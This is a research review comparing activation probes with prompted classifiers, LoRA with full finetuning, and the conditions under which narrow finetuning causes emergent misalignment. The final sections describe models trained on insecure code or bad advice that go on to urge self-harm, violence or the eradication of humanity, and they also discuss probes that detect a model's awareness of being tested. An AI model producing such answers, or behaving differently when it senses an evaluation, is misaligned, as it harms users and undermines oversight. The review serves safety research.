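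McKenzie and colleagues' best probes had an average AUC above 0.91. They outperformed the 1-billion-parameter models and Gemma-3-12B, both finetuned and prompted, as well as a prompted Llama-3.1-8B. A finetuned Llama-3.1-8B and prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters outperformed the probes. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best of the other classifiers caught 55%.

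In the only one of these comparisons that uses the same model for both methods, Llama-3.3-70B gave better results with a prompt than with a probe, although the researchers chose the prompt from four templates using examples from four of the six test datasets. The finetuned models had at most 12 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether finetuning generalizes better or worse than probing.

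The ranking also changed from one dataset to another, and McKenzie and colleagues do not know why. The probes beat every classifier except the prompted 70-billion-parameter model on a collection of prompts written to provoke harmful replies, but did worse than nearly all the classifiers on a mental health dataset.

Training settings also affected the results. For Gemma-3-12B, changing the number of batches per weight update raised the AUC on conversations involving tools from below 0.7 to about 0.9. Results from finetuned models varied considerably between random seeds.

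In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) reported better results for probes. With enough training data, probes on GPT-4o could outperform the model's own zero-shot classifications. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their own larger distribution shift and more carefully chosen prompts. The shift probably matters more, because their probes also overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model once the training data included examples from the test datasets. As few as 32 such examples helped noticeably. A zero-shot prompt is not fitted to any training data, so its performance relative to probes improves as the shift grows.

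Tillman and Mossing tested generalization only on detecting harassment and violence. They ran four tests, in which they trained on English text and tested on other languages, or varied whether the text was a single message or a multi-turn conversation. They compared three kinds of probe, matched for in-distribution performance. Probes that read activations from a prompt containing a question about the text did at least as well out-of-distribution as plain probes in all four tests. Probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts, did worse than plain probes in two of the tests.

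Results also depend on how a probe combines information from different tokens, and the two studies disagree about the best way. McKenzie and colleagues got consistently poor results from the last token alone and good ones from averaging over all tokens, whereas Tillman and Mossing found a similar kind of averaging much worse than using the last token. A finding that probes generalize badly may therefore apply to only one probe design.

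### Truth directions with and without instructions

When a linear probe learns to separate true statements from false ones, its weights define a truth direction in the model's activations. If models represented truth in a single general way, a direction found with one kind of statement should work for others. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine kinds of statement, including

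- simple facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France", along with negated facts and pairs of facts
- counts, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five
- sums with one, two or three operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52"

They trained a probe at every layer, first on the statements alone and then with the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. They also tried other instructions to assess the statement.

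A probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUC of 0.96 on the three kinds of factual retrieval (simple facts, negated facts and pairs) without instructions, and 1.0 with them. Instructions helped more on two-operation sums, where the probe transferred only weakly without them but reached 0.96 with them. A researcher who tested only bare statements might conclude that the model represents the truth of facts and of two-step arithmetic differently, but with an added instruction might conclude that it uses much the same direction for both.

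The directions also changed. For factual retrieval, the direction found with the question was almost perpendicular to the one found without it. But different wordings of the question gave similar directions.

Poulis and colleagues tested whether any extra text would have the same effect by replacing the question with "Green table running bright" or "Read the following sentence" and keeping "Answer:" at the end. Both replacements changed the direction somewhat, but transfer was much the same as without instructions. Keeping the question and removing "Answer:" also left the direction close to the original. The effect seems to require both a question about correctness and a cue for the model to reply. One possible explanation is that the probe then detects the model's upcoming answer, which would have a similar form for facts and sums.

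Transfer to the counting tasks stayed poor with every prompt. Without instructions, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The benefit of instructions also varied between models. In two Gemma models, instructions improved transfer to simple facts mainly when the probe was trained on counting rather than arithmetic.

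The choice of layer can reverse a finding. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on simple facts had an AUC close to 1 on new facts and close to 0 on negated ones, so it ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Results from the early layers alone would suggest that the model has no general representation of truth, when it may just not have computed one by that point.

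### When prompts make probes worse

Adding instructions to a prompt can also make a probe less effective. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question was correct. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, asking the model for reasoning did not lower its accuracy, but it often made correct and incorrect answers harder for a probe to tell apart. Asking for a one-sentence explanation generally hurt the probe most, and longer reasoning partly restored its performance. Srey and colleagues suggest that short explanations add stock phrases with little information about correctness.

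They also compared 19 kinds of input to the probes, from raw activations to summaries such as the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens. Probes on raw activations and attention patterns were hard to beat in-distribution, but their advantage shrank considerably on new datasets, where some of the summaries held up better. More complex probes generally did worse than linear ones when transferred to new datasets. As in GENIES, the best classifier in-distribution was often not the best on new kinds of data.

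### Probe directions built from contrasting prompts

Some probes depend on wording more directly, because two sets of prompts define the property the probe is supposed to measure. To find a direction for evaluation awareness (a model's sense that someone is testing it), researchers average the model's activations on prompts that announce a test and subtract the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and paired them in all 36 combinations, keeping the task text identical.

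Two directions built from the same pair of wordings, each using a different half of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37. Collecting more tasks therefore makes the direction for one pair of wordings more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the directions for other pairs.

The wording also determined whether larger models appeared more aware of being tested. Noël measured the correlation between probe score and model size in four Qwen2.5 models. Pairing one description of a test with each of three descriptions of ordinary use gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two earlier studies had reported correlations of opposite sign, both within this range.

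Correlations based on four models would often differ in sign by chance. But when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test items, each pair of wordings gave similar correlations on both halves, so the wording has a consistent effect. Both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families. In the Qwen2.5 models, differences between models explained only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Much of the rest came from models responding differently to the same wording, which averaging over many wordings would reduce. On generous assumptions, a reliable comparison between models would need about nine wordings.

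These results don't apply directly to the truth directions found by Poulis and colleagues, who labeled statements using facts and arithmetic and put the same instruction around true and false ones. In Noël's design, only the wording separates the two classes, so changing it amounts to changing the training data. Some truthfulness probes also use contrasting prompts, so the same concern applies to them, but Noël did not test any.

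### Combining a prompt with a probe

The probes with questions in their prompts are an example of what Tillman and Mossing call prompted probing. They add a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and train a probe on the activation at the point where the model would answer, so the model doesn't have to produce the answer.

Such methods blur the line between prompting and probing, which was already thinner than it looks. When a model is about to answer "Yes" or "No", it gives each word a score by multiplying its final activation h by a list of output weights, u. The difference between the two scores is

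score(Yes) − score(No) = (u_Yes − u_No)·h

where h includes the model's last normalization step. This has the same form as a linear probe's score, w·h + b, with b = 0 and w fixed by the model's earlier training. A prompted verdict is in effect a linear probe on the last layer that nobody had to train for the task.

A plain probe and a prompted verdict therefore differ in both the text the model processes and the weights that turn its activation into a decision.

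| | Weights from the model's own output layer | Weights trained on labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | No verdict to read | Plain probe |
| Text and a question | Prompted verdict | Prompted probe |

If a prompted probe generalizes well, either the probing or the prompting could be responsible. Comparing it with an unprompted probe and with the model's own verdict can separate these explanations. On GPT-4o, adding the question improved probes most when there were few training examples, and training the probe improved on the model's own verdict when there were many. When Tillman and Mossing gave a classifier both the prompted probe's score and the difference between "Yes" and "No", it did no better than the better of the two alone, so the two probably draw on much the same information.

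Adding a question doesn't always help a probe. Clymer and colleagues tried two versions of a mean-difference probe that reads whole layers instead of attention heads. The version without a question scored 9% on the 15 hardest shifts. The version that asked the model to consider how far the response followed the instruction scored 4%. The model, LLaMA-30B, had not been trained to follow instructions, which may be why the question did not help. The second version also read a different token, so the question may not be what lowered the score.

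Amini and Ciaramita (2023), in *In-Context Probing*, put an instruction before the text and trained a probe on the resulting activations. They used FLAN-T5 models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters and wrote five versions of the instruction for each of three tasks. With few-shot prompting, small changes in wording could reduce performance to near chance on the task of judging whether evidence supports a climate claim. The probe's performance hardly changed with the wording, and in the smaller models the probe did much better than few-shot prompting on two of the three tasks.

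This stability is consistent with the changes in direction that Poulis and colleagues found. A probe trained and tested with the same instruction can score well whatever the instruction is, even if the direction it learns would fail with a different instruction. Amini and Ciaramita varied the wording but did not test the probes on new kinds of text, so their result concerns sensitivity to prompts, not distribution shift.

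They also gave each method the number of examples that suited it best, which averaged 3 for few-shot prompting and 170 for the probe. Even with 40 examples, the probe was competitive with few-shot prompting and varied much less with the wording. They report that the probe was about as accurate and stable as finetuning, although it had between ten thousand and a million times fewer trained parameters.

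## Code, mathematics and reasoning: LoRA and full finetuning

LoRA can often match full finetuning's score on the training task. The two models may still differ in what they have forgotten and how they handle new kinds of problems, so a generalization finding obtained with LoRA may not hold for full finetuning.

Researchers often use LoRA in place of full finetuning because it takes less compute. For example, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used rank-16 LoRA to study how far training on near-copies of benchmark questions helps with other questions. The paper justifies this by citing evidence that LoRA at a sufficient rank does about as well as full finetuning on reasoning tasks. It also argues that any limits of LoRA affect all its experimental conditions equally, so comparisons between them are still valid.

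For this purpose, LoRA and full finetuning would have to preserve the model's earlier abilities equally well and produce similar behaviour on new inputs, in addition to achieving equal task scores.

### Task scores in code and mathematics

The evidence that the paper cites comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), who compared the methods in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics in two ways. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python programs or mathematical web pages, and instruction finetuning used questions with answers (73 million tokens for code, 103 million for mathematics). They searched for the best learning rate for each method and tested the models on 164 programming problems and on GSM8K. These are the highest shares of problems solved:

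| Training | Full finetuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.263 | 0.224 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.293 | 0.203 |
| Code, instruction finetuning | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Mathematics, instruction finetuning | 0.642 | 0.634 |

With instruction finetuning, rank-256 LoRA matched full finetuning on code and nearly matched it on mathematics, although in mathematics it took eight epochs to reach its best score and full finetuning took four. Lower ranks did much worse on code, with rank 16 scoring 0.358 and rank 64 scoring 0.417 after four epochs. These results give little support for using rank 16 as a substitute for full finetuning, at least on code.

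The tie between LoRA and full finetuning on code also depends on the sampling settings. When Biderman and colleagues made the sampling more random, full finetuning beat rank-256 LoRA unless each model had at least 64 attempts at a problem.

Thinking Machines Lab reached a more favourable conclusion about LoRA. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on instruction and reasoning data, with ranks from 1 to 512 and a separate search for each learning rate. High-rank LoRA reduced the loss about as fast as full finetuning, while lower ranks fell behind after a number of steps that depended on the rank. Besides a suitable learning rate, LoRA needed three things to keep up:

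- enough parameters for the amount of information in the data
- adapters on all layers, especially the feedforward layers, which hold most of a model's weights
- batches that were not too large

Limited capacity could explain LoRA's failure in continued pretraining. A rank-256 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, has about 0.7 billion parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines Lab cites, it can store about 1.4 billion bits. Memorizing 20 billion tokens at roughly 1 bit each would take 20 billion bits, about 14 times as many, though learning to generalize would take fewer.

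The same estimate does not explain the low scores on code after instruction finetuning, because the dataset contains about 73 million bits and a rank-16 LoRA should be able to store about 88 million. Part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from what they measured. Thinking Machines Lab compared losses in its supervised experiments, and two models with similar losses could still differ in how often they write a working program.

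Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-1 LoRA matched full finetuning in reinforcement learning. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each gives the model about 320,000 bits of information, if each attempt yields one bit for being right or wrong. A rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has over nine times that many parameters, so it has enough capacity to store this information.

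LoRA may also lose more than full finetuning from a poorly chosen learning rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, accuracy in spotting unsafe prompts was lower at the learning rate fixed in advance than at each method's best rate, by 3.4 points for LoRA and 0.2 points for full finetuning. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) adds that a learning rate that works well for one rank or initialization can work badly for another. The learning rate also affects comparisons between versions of LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that several versions reached similar mathematics scores once each had a well-tuned rate.

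### How strong pretraining can slow LoRA

LoRA may also learn slowly because the pretrained model is already good. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026) analyse this in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, using a small model that has to learn a single direction. In the simplest case, the correct output is w·x, where w has length 1. Pretraining has supplied μw, with μ between 0 and 1, and a rank-1 LoRA adds uv, where u is a number and v is a direction of length 1. Writing m for v·w, the average squared error on random inputs is

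(1 − μ)² − 2(1 − μ)um + u²

Both u and m start close to zero. Gradient descent changes u in proportion to (1 − μ)m − u, and m in proportion to (1 − μ)u. Each depends on the other to grow, so progress is slow at first. With very small steps, both grow exponentially at a rate proportional to

−1 + √(1 + 4(1 − μ)²)

This is 0.414 for μ = 0.5 and 0.020 for μ = 0.9, so the better-pretrained model takes about 21 times as long to start improving. Full finetuning has no such delay in this example, because it changes μw directly and shrinks the error by the same proportion at each step, whatever μ is.

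A model that learns slowly at first does not necessarily end up worse. The model with μ = 0.9 begins with an error of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the other model, and may be good enough without any finetuning. But Nwemadji and colleagues also trained vision transformers with LoRA and found that later pretraining checkpoints, although better at the original task, could end up worse at the new one. Under-training is therefore one possible reason why LoRA might do badly on a heavily pretrained model.

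### What the models forget

To measure forgetting, Biderman and colleagues averaged each model's scores on three tests of common sense and school science. After instruction finetuning on code, the average was 0.509 for rank-64 LoRA and 0.414 for full finetuning. The LoRA model had learned less about programming, so this comparison doesn't show whether LoRA forgets less for the same amount of learning. Rank-256 LoRA provides better evidence because it matched full finetuning on code and still forgot less. In mathematics, rank-256 LoRA forgot almost as much as full finetuning, with averages of 0.567 and 0.559 after 16 epochs.

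Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, finetuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks with both LoRA and full finetuning, and the two methods reached about the same accuracy. They then measured how well each finetuned model still predicted missing words in text like RoBERTa's pretraining data. The LoRA model forgot less for all six tasks, so learning less cannot be the only reason LoRA forgets less.

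Full finetuning can also forget less if researchers lower its learning rate. Suppose that at the best rate for the new task, full finetuning scores 64% on that task and 55% on older ones, while LoRA scores 62% and 58%, so LoRA has learned less and forgotten less. If full finetuning scores 63% and 59% at a lower rate, it beats LoRA on both.

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried many learning rates and saved checkpoints throughout training. In their GPT-2 experiments, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully finetuned checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, as long as full finetuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result.

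Their small GPT-2 models learned mathematics, code and instruction-following, but their test on Llama-2-7B covered only mathematics. Biderman and colleagues had already found that full finetuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting in mathematics, so LoRA's advantage on code may still hold for models of that size. However, LoRA does not always forget less for a given amount of learning.

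### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also looked for differences in the weights. A singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along one direction, v, multiplies that amount by a strength, σ, and produces an output along another direction, u. The directions are called singular vectors and the strengths singular values. The u directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the v directions, and the strongest part comes first.

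An intruder dimension is a strong singular vector in the finetuned matrix that resembles none of the singular vectors in the pretrained one. To find them, the researchers take the ten strongest singular vectors after finetuning and compute the cosine similarity of each with every pretrained singular vector. If the highest similarity is below a threshold, such as 0.5, the vector counts as an intruder. A vector can be an intruder even when the pretrained vectors span the whole space, because it can be a mixture of many of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly across all the pretrained vectors has a similarity of only 1/64 with each.

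LoRA versions of Llama-2-7B contained intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256, while fully finetuned models had almost none. A LoRA of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none, so the low rank of the update seems to matter.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied the strength of the top intruder in each matrix by a factor λ. The new matrix is

W′ = W + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

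where W is the finetuned matrix. Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and λ = 0 removes the intruder. In a rank-256 model trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting. So did weakening pretrained singular vectors of similar strength, which rules out the possibility that shrinking any strong part of the matrix would help.

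This is good evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting. They can't explain why full finetuning forgets, since full finetuning produces hardly any intruders. Counting them may help someone choose between two LoRA models with the same task score, but it doesn't show whether a LoRA model has forgotten more than a fully finetuned one.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain the difference between LoRA and full finetuning in *The Intruder Threshold*. Suppose the largest singular value of a pretrained matrix is 10. A LoRA update with a strength of 12 in one new direction becomes the strongest part of the matrix. If full finetuning spreads an update of the same overall size evenly over 400 directions, each has a strength of 12/√400 = 0.6 and none stands out. In their experiments, full finetuning spread its updates over roughly 345 to 385 directions, and the strongest new direction typically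 reached less than 1% of the strength needed to create an intruder.

They calculate that threshold for each matrix from its pretrained singular values. Their prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices. Using each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices would have done as well, but that median is known only after measuring. The calculation also separated matrices with intruders from those without them fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.89.

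The same LoRA settings can be harmless for one model and damaging for another. At rank 256 and the same learning rate, 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B contained intruders, compared with none in OLMo-2-7B. Halving Mistral's learning rate reduced the share to 27% and cut the rise in perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of forgetting, from 4.71 to 1.12. Accuracy on GSM8K did not fall. Halving the rate made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-7B, which had forgotten little at the original rate.

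### When LoRA forgets as much or more

LoRA's advantage in retention can disappear if the learning rate is too high. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI with rank-8 LoRA at several learning rates. At high rates, LoRA produced many intruder dimensions (high-ranking singular vectors unlike those of the pretrained weights) and forgot more than their fully finetuned model, although test accuracy was not related to the number of intruder dimensions. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found that LoRA forgot less than other parameter-efficient methods in 9 of 12 settings, but forgot the most in one setting where the learning rate chosen for task performance was unusually high.

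Studies disagree about whether LoRA or full finetuning causes more forgetting when a model is trained on several tasks in sequence. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each LoRA into the weights before starting the next, LoRA lost earlier abilities faster than full finetuning, and intruder dimensions accumulated with each task. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite with BERT. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points under full finetuning and 0.6 under LoRA. Full finetuning still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA must have learned the tasks much less well initially.

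Results also differ for single tasks. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA made reasoning models about as safe as full finetuning did and preserved more of their ability in mathematics, science and code. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), the two methods caused similar amounts of forgetting. The paper suggests that translation was already familiar to the models and required less change than code or mathematics. Familiarity would not explain the similar forgetting in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), in which both methods taught a small Qwen model about the same number of new medical answers. The model forgot 286 answers it had known with LoRA and 264 with full finetuning.

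A model can lose abilities even when it is finetuned using LoRA at a low rank. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a reasoning model did significantly worse on two programming benchmarks after nine epochs of rank-8 LoRA than after full finetuning.

### New kinds of problem

Models with the same score can still behave differently. When Biderman and colleagues collected 50 programs per problem from each model, the fully finetuned model wrote fewer distinct programs than the original model, and the LoRA model fell in between. In Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning experiments, however, LoRA and full finetuning did similarly well on competition problems harder than the training problems, and both led models to check their work and backtrack.

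Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to more varied problems in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on solutions to abstract puzzles, written by one of two larger models. Each puzzle required one form of reasoning:

- deduction: find truth values that satisfy a logical formula
- induction: continue a sequence of numbers
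- abduction: work backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true

They also trained on a mixture of all three. The out-of-distribution test used five sets of problems in ordinary language, including detective stories and claims to check. Full finetuning had a higher average score than LoRA in 10 of 16 comparisons. The two methods' overall averages across the 16 comparisons differed by less than 0.2 points, but the gap within a single comparison was typically about 2 points and reached 5.4.

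Cao and colleagues conclude that training on deduction transfers best and abduction worst, partly from the best scores that any of their four training methods achieved. The order looks different for each method alone. These are average scores on the ordinary-language problems, over both trained models and both sources of solutions:

| Training puzzles | Full finetuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 59.9% | 61.6% |
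| Induction | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Abduction | 62.7% | 61.0% |

Before training, the two models averaged 61.9%. Abduction ranks first under full finetuning and deduction ranks first under LoRA, so the claim that deduction transfers best depends on the finetuning method.

Most of abduction's lead over deduction under full finetuning comes from one case, in which Llama learned deduction from Qwen's solutions. Full finetuning raised Llama's accuracy on deduction puzzles from 14% to 67%, while LoRA raised it to only 39%. But on a test of choosing the most likely explanation for an everyday event, accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under full finetuning and to 70% under LoRA. LoRA's average is therefore better in this case because the model forgot less, not because it learned more from the puzzles. When a model could already solve some of the new problems it is tested on, its score reflects both transfer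 and forgetting.

The comparison may also be unfair to LoRA. Cao and colleagues used a maximum learning rate of 0.000005 for every method, a tenth of the lowest rate that Biderman and colleagues usually found best for LoRA. They also used ranks of 512 and 1,024, which are far higher than usual and add about 2.7 billion parameters to models with 8 billion. The results may not carry over to the low-rank LoRA that most researchers use.

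Still, they weaken the argument that LoRA's limits affect all conditions equally. Using the same method throughout makes a comparison consistent, but the method can work better with one kind of training data than another. In the study of near-copied benchmark questions, for instance, a rank-16 LoRA might limit memorization of the training questions more than it limits learning a general strategy. Repeating the main comparison with full finetuning, on a smaller model if necessary, would show whether the finding depends on LoRA.

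## Emergent misalignment: LoRA, full finetuning, prompts and steering

In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on ordinary coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and called for the eradication of humanity. The training examples did not point out the security flaws or state a harmful intent. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, and a version of their work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

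Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky investment tips and many other narrow datasets. Most used LoRA, often at rank 32, as in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). The effect also occurs with full finetuning, with examples in a prompt, and with steering vectors, which change a model's activations directly. But in one family of models, the original insecure code dataset produced misalignment under LoRA and almost none under full finetuning.

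### How researchers score misalignment

Betley and colleagues ask the finetuned model eight open-ended questions, none of them about code. In one, the user says that they are bored. The model answers each question many times, and a second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and, separately, on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsense, which finetuned models sometimes produce.

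Studies calculate the rate of misaligned answers differently. Betley and colleagues report it as a share of coherent answers, while Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, report it as a share of all answers. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialized for code, the rate was 6.6% of coherent answers and 4.8% of all answers.

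The judge and the exact threshold matter more. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers several times, changing only the judge and whether an alignment score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned:

| Training data | Judge | Below 30 | 30 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad legal advice | GPT-4o mini | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Unpopular tastes in art and music | GPT-4o mini | 3.7% | 9.6% |
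| Unpopular tastes in art and music | GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 12.9% |

A judge model that tends to give round numbers will often score an answer at exactly 30, so many classifications depend on which side of the cutoff 30 falls. Gupta and colleagues also averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o mini gave each one, which seldom produces exactly 30. With this method, the rate for legal advice was 32.7% under either rule. They also note that the judge's usual instructions include a statement that the researcher is worried the model might be harmful, which could bias the scores.

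A rate of 4% in one study and 8% in another may therefore describe equally misaligned models. Comparisons within a study are safer, as long as the study applies the same judge and the same rule to every model.

### The same insecure code under LoRA and full finetuning

Drake and Eberstadt made such a comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They used both the pretrained model (base) and its instruction-tuned version (instruct). They trained each version for one epoch on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code, once with rank-32 LoRA and once with full finetuning. These are the misaligned shares of all answers:

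| Starting model | LoRA | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Base | 1.8% | 0.1% |

As a control, they trained the same models on secure code. For the instruct model with LoRA, the rate was 3.3 percentage points higher after insecure code than after secure code (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 6.3). With full finetuning, the difference was 0.2 points, and the interval included zero.

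The rate of misaligned answers stayed near zero in all four repetitions of full finetuning on insecure code. LoRA results varied more between runs. One run produced a single misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, so a researcher who had trained only that model would have found no effect.

Drake and Eberstadt then varied the rank, with one run at each:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
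|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Broad misalignment falls as the rank rises. The table reports prose answers separately because models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which the judge can hardly score as hostile. The share of answers in prose fell from about 80% to 12% over the series, which could explain part of the drop in the first column. The misalignment rate among prose answers also falls, although at rank 64 it is based on only about a hundred answers.

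### Learning rates, epochs and answers in code

To test whether full finetuning looked safe only because of its settings, Drake and Eberstadt repeated it with three learning rates and one to three epochs. At most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned in any run. They also asked a fully finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to reason before answering. This raised the share of answers written in prose from 26% to 88%, but only 2 of the 114 coherent prose answers were misaligned.

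Drake and Eberstadt do not report a similar search for LoRA. They used a learning rate of 0.00001, half the rate for full finetuning, although LoRA usually needs a much higher one. But their variant of LoRA divides α by √r instead of r. With α = 64 and r = 32, the scale s is 64/√32 ≈ 11.3 instead of 2, which partly compensates for the low rate. Still, LoRA might have learned the coding task better at a higher rate, and these runs don't show whether the model would then have been more or less misaligned.

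Drake and Eberstadt's results are good evidence that LoRA and full finetuning led to different results on this model, rather than to the same result at different speeds. If LoRA had stopped at an earlier stage of the same process, full finetuning should pass through a misaligned phase. They measured the misalignment rate at eight points during full finetuning. It was highest at the first point, after 11 steps, when it was 0.75%, and the control trained on secure code had a similar rate at that step (0.88%).

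### Bad advice under full finetuning

Full finetuning can also cause misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fully finetuned the same models on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice and found misalignment rates of 22.1% for the instruct model and 21.3% for the base model. Training on good medical advice gave rates of 1% or less. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family reached about 24% after training on the bad advice.

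Earlier researchers had found the effect under full finetuning. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared full finetuning with LoRA at that size, also using openly harmful text. These researchers changed the training data as well as the method, so their findings don't contradict the result for insecure code. A 2025 OpenAI study is harder to reconcile with that result, because full finetuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o.

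Full finetuning on harmful advice can cause more misalignment than LoRA. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on risky financial advice and on subtly wrong professional advice. Full finetuning misaligned all four, with misalignment rates of 17% to 37%. When trained on the professional advice, Qwen 2.5 7B had a rate of 12% to 18% with rank-16 LoRA and 28% to 34% with full finetuning.

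Their rank series also runs the other way from Drake and Eberstadt's:

| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 10% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 19% | 25% |
| All four | 7% | 23% | 29% |

These experiments used sycophantic answers, insecure code and bad medical advice, with one run for each combination. Nghiem and colleagues report one rate per model and rank, not one per dataset, so the trend for insecure code alone could differ.

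Nghiem and colleagues' low-rank models may have been less misaligned because they learned less. Each run used only 1,000 examples and applied LoRA to two matrices in each attention layer, while Drake and Eberstadt used 6,000 examples and adapted every linear layer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment grew as training loss fell in most of their LoRA experiments. A higher-rank model that fits harmful advice more closely should then be more misaligned, as Nghiem and colleagues found. Drake and Eberstadt's results on insecure code don't fit this pattern, because their rank-64 model wrote the most insecure code but gave the fewest misaligned answers. Comparing ranks at equal training loss, on both kinds of data, would show whether the data or the amount of learning explains the disagreement.

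### A direction for misaligned answers

Drake and Eberstadt also measured what each method did to the activations. They took the mean difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers, much as GENIES did for good and bad responses, and scaled it to length 1. This gives the persona direction, P, so called because some researchers think finetuning brings out a malicious character that the model learned in pretraining.

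Next, they ran a fixed set of inputs through the model before and after finetuning. The difference between the two average activations is the drift, Δ. The cosine similarity

cos(Δ, P) = Δ·P / ‖Δ‖

is positive if finetuning moved the activations towards those of misaligned answers and negative if it moved them away. For the instruct model trained on insecure code, the values were

- +0.17 with rank-1 LoRA
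- +0.11 with rank 32
- +0.05 with rank 64
- −0.10 with full finetuning

All of these cosines are small. The squared cosine is the share of the drift's squared length that lies along P, and this share is only about 3% even for the rank-1 LoRA.

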